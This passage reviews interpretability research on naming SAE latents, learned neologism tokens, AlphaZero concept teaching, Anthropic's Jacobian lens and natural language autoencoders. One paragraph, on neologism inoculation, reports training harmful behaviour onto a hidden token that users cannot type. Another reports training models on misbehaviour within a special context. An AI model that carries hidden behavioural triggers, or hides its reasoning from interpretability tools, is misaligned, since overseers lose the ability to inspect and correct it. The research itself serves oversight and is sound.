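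The DECODE percentages are also rough. Each researcher gave a final verdict on only about 100 latents, and a classifier trained on those verdicts was used to classify the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the researchers' verdicts and the classifier's against a set of 233 latents that one of them had labelled with the help of a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the researchers' verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's 0.23 to 0.29, although the set contained many difficult cases.

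Relying on the automatic scores alone would have been worse in one respect, because fixed score thresholds classified 58% of the latents without a coherent pattern in the same set as well-explained. A latent may therefore score highly even when it matches no nameable category, or when its name is too broad or too narrow.

Filtering latents can hide most of these problems. Meng and colleagues used a language model to discard latents whose examples were inconsistent or whose labels were vague or inaccurate. When they inspected 50 of the remaining pairs, the examples were generally coherent and the labels fitted them. Someone who saw only those 50 might conclude that nearly every latent has a name.

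How often two labels for a latent agree depends on which latents are sampled, even among those that pass a strict filter. Meng and colleagues trained a model to write labels from a latent's direction, and compared its labels with the existing ones. The labels agreed for 56% of filtered latents from across the dictionary, but for 81% of those near its beginning, where the dictionary's Matryoshka design encourages latents to be general. These figures don't measure differences in granularity, because the judge counted two labels as agreeing if one was a broader or narrower version of the other, such as "dog" and "terrier".

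Language models seem quite capable of naming a category when the evidence for it is clear. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested this for Atlas, a library of 33,732 concepts that the company Guide Labs built to train its own models. After a language model had tagged millions of pieces of text, the researchers grouped similar tags and had a model name each group. They discarded about 17,000 of the original 80,000 groups as incoherent and merged many of the others.

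Nine people then wrote names for 100 concepts using only word lists. Each list contained the words most characteristic of a concept, meaning those whose frequency in its texts was highest relative to their frequency overall. The participants also rated how clearly each list pointed to a concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses, a borderline case in 27%, and none in 17%.

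In a second test, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Atlas (language model) | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

The language model's names did better than those people had written from the same word lists the raters saw. However, Atlas concepts began as tags in words, and the least coherent groups had already been removed. The study shows that a model can name categories that people recognise, but not that the features inside a network are such categories. Together with the 77.5% of random latents that had no clear pattern, it suggests that better writing would fix only some of the bad labels, because the others belong to latents for which nobody has found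 a category.

A random sample of latents can be used to estimate how much of a dictionary someone can usefully search by label. An overseer may care more about understanding a particular decision, which depends on the latents that contributed most to it. Those latents may be easier or harder to name than average. Colin and colleagues chose latents roughly by their contribution to decisions, but only for image classification, and they did not test whether people's descriptions were too broad.

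## Teaching new words and concepts where none exist

When no existing word fits a feature, people may still be able to learn what it covers and name it. "Doomscrolling," for example, is a recent word for a habit that English speakers previously had to describe at length. Researchers have tried something similar with neural networks, either by adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary or by teaching people a concept from examples without using a word.

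### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and expect even concepts that seem to match to differ on close inspection. They see interpretability as a communication problem, because people need ways to refer to a machine's concepts and to convey their own to the machine. They propose coining neologisms, new words that each stand for one human or machine concept.

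A useful word must be neither too detailed nor too general. A word for one exact arrangement of chairs around a table would rarely be useful, and a listener learns almost nothing from the word "thing". Hewitt and colleagues compare the overly detailed word to a complete account of a network's circuits, and the overly general one to tests of only its outputs.

A new word also avoids the assumptions that come with an old one. In 2017 OpenAI described a neuron that tracks whether text is positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentimentₘ", with m for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

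One objection is that a long enough description can replace any new word. They largely agree, but descriptions are harder to reuse and combine than a word like "house", which fits easily into "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also reject the idea, which theories of convergence might suggest, that the gap will close as models improve, because a machine that surpasses people at a task has presumably learned something people haven't.

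### Training one new token

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before the first layer processes it. Hewitt and colleagues add a token to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new token.

Training uses prompts that contain the word, each with two answers. One answer (a) shows the intended behaviour and the other (b) doesn't. Let r be the change in an answer's log probability since training began. The loss is

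−log σ(β[r(a) − r(b)]) − log σ(β · r(a))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant, here 0.2. The first term makes a gain on b, and the second makes a more likely than it was at the start. Without the second term, both answers became less likely in early experiments and the model's writing deteriorated.

Their first new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600–1000 words". They trained the word for Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 700 instructions. In their test, the model never met the limits for this range or for 400–600 words when the request used "ensure", but many more of its answers did with the new word.

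The second word was for variety. They tested it by asking Gemma for a whole number from 1 to 9 and calculating the chance that it would give a particular number within n attempts. For random guesses, the chance is 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% after ten attempts and over 99% after forty. Without the new word, Gemma's answers were strongly skewed towards 5 and 7, so the chance was only about 20% even after a hundred attempts, averaged over the nine numbers. Adding the new word raised it substantially.

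English already has words for length and variety, so these experiments show only that a new token can convey a familiar concept more effectively. A third experiment tried to convey a concept from the model to people. Gemma rated seven of its own answers to each question from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Gemma then gave an average rating of 3.8 to answers requested with "extremely" and the new word, compared with 3.2 for those requested with "extremely not". In the published example of an "extremely not" answer, the model refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings, so they may account for much of the difference. Gemma's low ratings for refusals are worth knowing about, but anyone could also have found them by reading the ratings.

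### Asking a model to explain the word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model can explain a new word in ordinary language. They trained new words for seven kinds of answer on Gemma-3-4B, then asked the model for synonyms and descriptions. Although the training examples showed each kind of answer without describing it, the model described the deliberately wrong answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

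Because a model could simply make up an explanation, they put the explanation into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the behaviour was the same. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap closed between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples:

(score with the explanation − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, wrote the longer explanations in the table by summarizing Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word.

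| Kind of answer | New word | Longer explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The explanations worked nearly as well as the words on average, but a high score doesn't show that an explanation covers the same cases as the word. The explanation for wrong answers scored highest, and its instructions were to produce random words, misspellings and unfinished sentences. The training examples, however, were factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers. Gibberish is also wrong, so the explanation could score well while describing a different category.

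Gemini may also have based some of its summaries on examples of the behaviour in Gemma's replies rather than on Gemma's descriptions of it. The replies could contain examples because the prompts called for a description of the new kind of answer and then an answer of that kind. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for using "like".

Some of the synonyms, which the paper calls machine-only synonyms, work for the model but look unrelated to people. In an early informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word for single-sentence answers, after generating the claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking for "a lack answer" still cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap. It also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4.

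Each new word began with the embedding of an existing word, either "accurate" or "single", and Gemma's other synonyms may simply describe what was left of that starting word. The synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself, and those for the "like" word included "solitary", "lone" and "single". Asking for an "accurate" answer also closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so other adjectives might shorten answers too. Comparing the synonyms with unrelated adjectives would help to show which are real synonyms.

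One experiment came closer to teaching a concept without an everyday name. The researchers trained a word for answers that a Gemini model considers more probable than a reference answer, alongside words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. The word for probable answers worked 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But the word for short answers also produced a more probable answer 72% of the time, so the first word may have worked largely by making answers shorter. Hewitt and colleagues point out that asking for probable answers with many numbers rarely produced short ones, but only 24% of those answers were more probable than the reference.

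*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both papers, acknowledges that the conditions under which models can explain new words are still unknown.

### New words in other models

Later studies confirm that a learned word can change a model's behaviour, but plain English often works about as well. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words on Mistral 7B. For short answers, the learned word closed 95.5% of the gap, and the English instructions that had produced the training examples closed 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the word closed 69.2% and the instructions 85.7%.

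When a request contained both words, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues raised the average for requests with two words from 52% to 76% by training the words on more varied phrasings. When asked about the child-friendly word, Mistral gave sensible synonyms such as "childlike" and "simple", but also made up the word "Poornessily". Park and colleagues think this was an attempt at the new word itself.

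Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, used new words to hide behaviour from users. They trained a word for a harmful behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice about extreme sports, then trained the model on harmful answers labelled with that word so that it would associate the behaviour with the label. They removed the word before deployment. With an English label, a user could bring the behaviour back by typing the label. In one model, this produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the model trained with the new word. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment.

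A new word can also have blurred boundaries. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) taught a model a new token through documents about a special context in which AI systems may misbehave. Training the model on harmful answers in that context made it less misaligned elsewhere than ordinary training on the same answers did. But prompts resembling the training prompts brought back some of the misbehaviour even without the token, and an English label worked at least as well overall. *Concept Tokens* (2026) learns a word from definitions of its concept, so somebody must already be able to define it. The other studies also began with behaviour that the researchers could describe in English.

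### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts by example

Chess provides a better test of whether people can learn a concept they have no word for, because AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for directions in its activation space that would explain its plans. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones and looked for a sparse direction v such that

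v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and the worse continuation. The direction then represents something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

They searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's games varied along more directions than human games did. A study of a different chess network also suggests that late layers are a good place to look. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

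Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter compares how people and AlphaZero play, so it could let through an idea that players know but rarely use.

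Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
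| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which the paper reports as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these results imply a value of at least 0.3 if it measures variation across the thirteen concepts. The gain could still be significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published error suggests.

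The grandmaster study also had no control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set may well have been easier for some players. The solutions might also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, though Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for players who already search for unusual ideas. They did include a control when they taught the student network, which improved much less after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could have run a similar control with people by showing some grandmasters solutions to random positions.

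The study is better evidence that experts can learn to use a concept than that they can describe it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The same grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four. Yet Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term, because describing it in existing words will make it resemble familiar ideas.

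### Whether people could use the new words

People can use a learned word to request a behaviour, but they can't tell from the word what the behaviour is. The word's embedding is a list of numbers (4,096 in Mistral 7B) and is no easier to read than a feature's direction. Hewitt and colleagues count a word as successful if it is useful for communication, for example by letting people control the model. The hidden labels that Africa and Holmes trained can meet that standard even though users never learn what the labels mean.

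To understand a word, someone would have to use it, look at the answers and work out what they have in common, much as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves. Researchers could test this by showing people some answers and asking them to predict which new answers the word covers. The language-model studies measured only how the models' answers changed.

There would also be too many words for anyone to learn, since the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million latents in use. Teaching is also slow. World champions spent a long time on four example puzzles for each AlphaZero concept and then solved fewer than half of the new puzzles.

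Hewitt and colleagues expect that only words with many uses will stay in use, which would keep the vocabulary manageable. But frequent use is a poor guide to what an overseer needs to know. A feature for an unusual kind of deception might come up too rarely for anyone to learn its name, even though missing that deception even once could be serious.

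## Reading a model's state as single words

Describing a language model's internal state with its existing vocabulary avoids the slow work of teaching new words. The model's last step turns an activation into a score for every token in that vocabulary. Several methods apply this step early, to activations from the middle of the model, and list the tokens with the highest scores. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a recent version from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens (J-lens). The words it lists often describe what the model is working on, but they account for only a small part of the activation.

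### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A language model keeps a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, it multiplies this total by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token, to get the scores for the next token. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, which multiplies an earlier layer's activation by the same matrix.

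This works only if a direction means the same thing in every layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points out that features may be represented differently at different layers, and that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that makes the readout match the model's final prediction. But an overseer usually wants to see the steps towards an answer, and a method trained to predict the answer tends to leave them out.

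The J-lens instead measures what a change in the activation does. If h(t) is a layer's activation at token position t, a small change to it alters the final layer's activation at t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian matrix records how much each number in the final activation changes per unit change in each number of h(t). Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

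J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], with t′ ≥ t

They then read an activation h as

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J left every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.8 in one passage and 0.6 in another, but raises the score for "blue" by 0.9 in the first and lowers it by 0.9 in the second. The averages are 0.7 and 0, so the lens links this direction to "spider" and not to "blue".

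The lens also gives each token a direction of its own, its word vector:

v = Jᵀu

where u is the token's row of U, adjusted for the fixed part of the rescaling. A token ranks high when the activation points strongly along its word vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that, averaged over contexts, this is the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest. If "spider" tops the list, the state generally disposes the model to say "spider" now or later, even if it never does so in this conversation.

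Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers but gave fragments such as "vah" in earlier ones, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens showed that step most reliably, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two of them. In the first third of the model, the J-lens's word lists were mostly noise.

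Anthropic invited Neel Nanda to write *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), and he replicated the paper's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to help generate hypotheses but also to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

### Building activations from words

A ranked list doesn't show how much of an activation its words account for. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by rebuilding activations as weighted sums of word vectors. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a long enough sum could reproduce almost any activation, even one unrelated to words. They therefore limited each sum to a few word vectors, usually no more than 25, and allowed no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all activations that such a sum can produce. In two dimensions, with only one word vector per sum, it would be a set of rays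 from the origin, one for each token. An activation's J-space part is the point in the J-space closest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that part.

In the middle layers, once the reconstruction used about 25 word vectors, adding another typically improved it no more than adding a random direction would. These words explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

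Twenty-five words may represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model read a list that began with "shark", the readout already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words dominated the readout, whether or not they had appeared in the list. In lists of 80 related words, nearly all the words appeared somewhere in the middle layers within the first few items read. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animal words disappeared after a single colour.

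Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the word vectors of its members. If so, each word on the list is narrower than what the model represents, and a reader has to infer the category from the whole list. "Whale", "dolphin" and "seal" would suggest sea mammals, while "whale", "tiger" and "sparrow" would suggest animals. Someone who looked only at the top word might report "whale" instead of the category. However, the lens lists words that the model may say later, and almost any animal could come next in a list of animals, so the words might instead reflect an expectation of more members. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

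Related words may also appear together because of how the lens works. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) breaks the averaged matrix into channels, each of which carries one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. A word vector is a mixture of the input directions, each weighted by its channel's strength multiplied by how well the channel's output direction matches the word's row of U.

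Suppose two channels have strengths of 2 and 0.5. Let the row for "dog" be (0.8, 0.6) and the row for "sheep" be (0.8, −0.6), measured along the two outputs. The rows have a cosine similarity of only 0.28. The word vectors are (1.6, 0.3) and (1.6, −0.3), with a similarity of 0.93, so an activation that scores highly for one will usually score highly for the other. The lens separates the two words less clearly than the model's output does because they differ only along the second channel, which is weak.

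According to Ostrow and colleagues, a channel is strong if a change along its input direction grows through the layers and has a similar effect across positions and contexts. These conditions don't require the direction to match a concept people would name. They checked the theory on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where they could predict which directions the lens would favour.

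### Swapping the part that words can express

To measure how much of a concept lies in the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to tell them about a concept and recorded the activation just before its answer. They subtracted the average for 100 other concepts and approximated the result with 16 word vectors. The J-space part held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. Variance scales with squared length, so this part was about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25).

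The researchers then tested which part affects the model's answers. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers replaced the chosen item with another, such as soccer with rugby, and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

The other experiment involved an intermediate step that does not appear in the model's output. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the word vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 prompts of this kind, the researchers also derived a vector for the intermediate step without using the lens. The J-space part of this vector, built from 25 word vectors, typically held 10–15% of the variance.

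| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the top five answers | Answer changed to fit the new step |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant word strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

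The naming experiment is less surprising than it looks, because directions selected for their effect on the model's output ought to change that output. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, observe that the J-space was built to capture exactly reportability, the main test of conscious access in people. The researchers also scaled both parts to the same size, so the 59% and 5% compare directions rather than the amounts naturally present. The experiment with unspoken steps is stronger evidence because the model never outputs "spider", and it also shows a larger role for the remainder.

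The J-space part can be important despite its small share of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost any share of the variance. But the experiments don't show what the other 93% of a concept's vector represents. Some of it could be detail about soccer that would take a paragraph to describe, and some could have little to do with soccer.

### Features without a single word

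Gurnee and colleagues used an SAE with about a million latents to look at what lies outside the J-space. They passed each latent's direction through the lens and measured how sharply the scores peaked on a few tokens. One latent in the J-space responded to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1". Its top tokens were "limits", "Limit" and other forms of the word, although the model wasn't about to output any of them.

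After the researchers excluded latents that mainly predict the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed their threshold. Most of the latents with flat scores concerned syntax or bookkeeping. One tracked the variable in a loop that counts down, another tracked the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third tracked section headers in papers. The tokens the lens listed for them were unrelated to these roles.

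When a feature is outside the J-space, no small set of tokens stands out for it, but a longer phrase may still describe it. For example, "first digit of a page range in an academic citation" describes its latent well. A latent for a concept whose usual name takes several tokens could fail the test for the same reason. The 15% is therefore not an estimate of how many features have a human name, and it also depends on where an SAE splits or merges features.

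The lens itself may favour topics over syntax. It averages a change's effect over all later positions, and Ostrow and colleagues show that this suppresses effects that vary quickly from one token to the next. Their example of a quickly changing property is the type of word, while a document's topic stays the same. The averaging could therefore explain some of the division between nameable concepts inside the J-space and grammar outside it.

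But grammatical properties can enter the J-space when a task calls for them. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, the model used this property and gave an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When asked for the word's part of speech, the model used the same property, and adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the passage.

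Even inside the J-space, single words may be a poor fit for the directions the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next layer amplifies different directions. In the early part of the middle layers, it amplified the most word-like 1% of SAE latents more than it amplified the word vectors. They suggest that these latents may be closer to the model's own directions, because a word vector has to correspond to one token. This is plausible but not conclusive, because they compared a selected 1% of latents with word vectors in general, which probably include many for rare words and fragments.

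Nanda reports preliminary evidence of another kind of mismatch. When Qwen processes an ambiguous sentence, Chinese characters for "what does this mean" appear in the readout and seem to affect how the model interprets the sentence. If this finding is correct, the phrase describes something the model is doing rather than anything in the text, and a reader who took it as the text's topic would be mistaken.

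### Swapping a language and a line length

A word in the readout can be correct and still play no part in what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, followed by different tasks. The passages never named the language they were written in. While the model processed the task, the researchers swapped the word vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language, such as "Spanish" with "French".

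The researchers ran a similar experiment on line length. As described in the case reports, a Claude model represents its position in a line as a point on a curve and uses this to decide where to break the line. They moved any count in the forties to the corresponding value in the sixties.

| Swap | Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to French | Name the language | Spanish | French |
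| Spanish to French | Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Spanish to French | Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Spanish to French | Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Spanish to French | Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |
| Forties to sixties | Give the line length | 46 | 65 |
| Forties to sixties | Give the first letter of the line length | F | S |
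| Forties to sixties | Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks at about the right column | Same place |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The language swap did not change the passage, so the model could still have picked up the Spanish from it, but this was also true when it answered "French".

In one experiment, the lens showed "Spanish" about as often in every task, including the ones that didn't use it. In the other, number words were almost absent when the model only had to continue the text, but appeared at twenty positions in one passage when the model was asked how long the line was. An overseer could therefore wrongly conclude from a word's presence on the list that the model was using it, or from the absence of number words that the model wasn't tracking a quantity.

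Number words also match the count only loosely. When the researchers asked the model to count silently, the readout for a 40-character line included "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". In a separate test, they replaced one item's word vector with another's, such as France's with China's, while the model completed a fact about the first item, such as its capital. The correct answer for the new country came first in 42 of 48 country swaps, but none of the 48 number-word swaps worked. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't line up with the number tokens.

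Tasks that need several steps depend on the J-space, while many others don't. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. In the heaviest version, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The researchers can't yet predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

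### Concepts longer than one token

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes each J-space pattern as linked to a word. More precisely, each pattern is linked to a token, which may be only part of a word. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two entries that a reader has to connect. Nanda thinks concepts and tokens are very unlikely to match one to one. For example, many models split numbers into digits, but a model that works out twenty-two on the way to an answer probably has a direction for that number.

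Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with a template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word. They then found each word's direction by comparing the average activation at the end of its passages with the average for all the other words. On prompts with an unspoken step, the J-lens found the step much less often as the step's name grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Exchanging the directions for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But someone has to choose the word list in advance, and the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

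*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a later method that builds its list as it goes. It takes tokens from the J-lens list and has the model complete each one into a concept that fits the prompt, so "black" might become "black hole" or "black coffee". For each candidate, the method then gives the model a fixed instruction to keep that concept in mind, followed by the same unrelated sentence about Paris. The activations during that sentence, minus their usual values, give a direction for the candidate. Finally, the method ranks the candidates and all single tokens by how well their directions match the original activation.

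One example prompt described the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the answer was "event horizon". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

Gong and colleagues checked the directions with 500 words that are normally single tokens. They split each word in two ("airport" into "air" and "port", for example), derived a direction from the pieces, and compared it with the J-lens vectors of all 500 words. The original word was the closest match in at least 98% of cases for each of five open models. Using the first piece alone, or the average of the two, identified the original word in at most 67% of cases.

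They then tested the whole method on 2,400 prompts, each of which hinted at an unstated concept whose name is several tokens long. The table gives averages over the five models, except the last column, which gives the range.

| Method | Concept among the top ten | Same, if the researchers add it to the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 36.6% | 80–99% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 54.5% | 82–96% |
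| Template lens | 21.7% | 68–81% |

The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens with clearer readouts in early layers. Results depend heavily on the vocabulary, as they do with the labelled photographs used for image models. The template lens's list of 38,400 concepts included only 25.7% of the targets. When the target was supplied, its results came much closer to those of Concept Lens.

The candidates partly come from the prompt, so a good candidate may reflect the text rather than the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time. The ranking step partly guards against this because it ignores how likely the model was to propose a candidate. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and changed only the activation, the ranking shifted towards the concept that fitted the new activation. Swapping one concept's direction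 for another's also brought the expected new answer into the model's top ten in 28–61% of trials, compared with 2–5% for random directions.

Longer names can distinguish states that single words would not. A model answered that Noor was the youngest in two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. The readout favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the other.

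Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not represent the concepts their prompts imply, so they have no certain answer to compare a readout with. The tests also provide little evidence about granularity. If a prompt implied golden retrievers, the directions for "golden retriever", "hunting dog" and "family pet" could all be close to the activation. The readout would count as a success as long as "golden retriever" was in the top ten, even if a broader phrase ranked first.

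## Free-text descriptions and models' reports about themselves

A sentence can state what connects a list of words, which the reader would otherwise have to work out. It can also describe a feature that no single word fits, such as one for the first digit of a page range. Several methods therefore train a language model to describe activations in ordinary text. However, a fluent model can invent plausible details or write descriptions too general to be wrong.

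### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. It consists of two language models, each a modified copy of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with an activation h, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs, z, to describe it. The reconstructor sees only these paragraphs and produces an estimate of h, written R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

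L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Both models need a warm start because a language model has not been trained on mid-layer activations in place of words and writes nonsense about them. The researchers cut ordinary text off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the four or five features that would most help a language model predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

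Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its initial way of writing. The loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved.

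### Why variance explained is not the share put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't imply that the descriptions put 60 to 80% of an activation's content into words.

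One reason is that variance measures how much activations differ along a direction, not how much the difference matters. Suppose activations vary along only two directions, with a variance of 0.7 for a text's general subject and 0.3 for its details. A description that always gets the subject right but never mentions a detail has an FVE of 0.7. The missing details may still be important. In the J-space experiments, a small share of a concept's variance had a large effect on the model's answers.

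The reconstructor can also fill in details that the text leaves out. If a description mentions a Korean royal chronicle, the reconstructor can infer formal prose, dates and the names of officials, because these usually occur together. The estimate may then match the activation on all these details, even though the description doesn't mention them.

A text can identify an activation without describing it correctly, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this its main objection to the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information used to reconstruct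 the activation.

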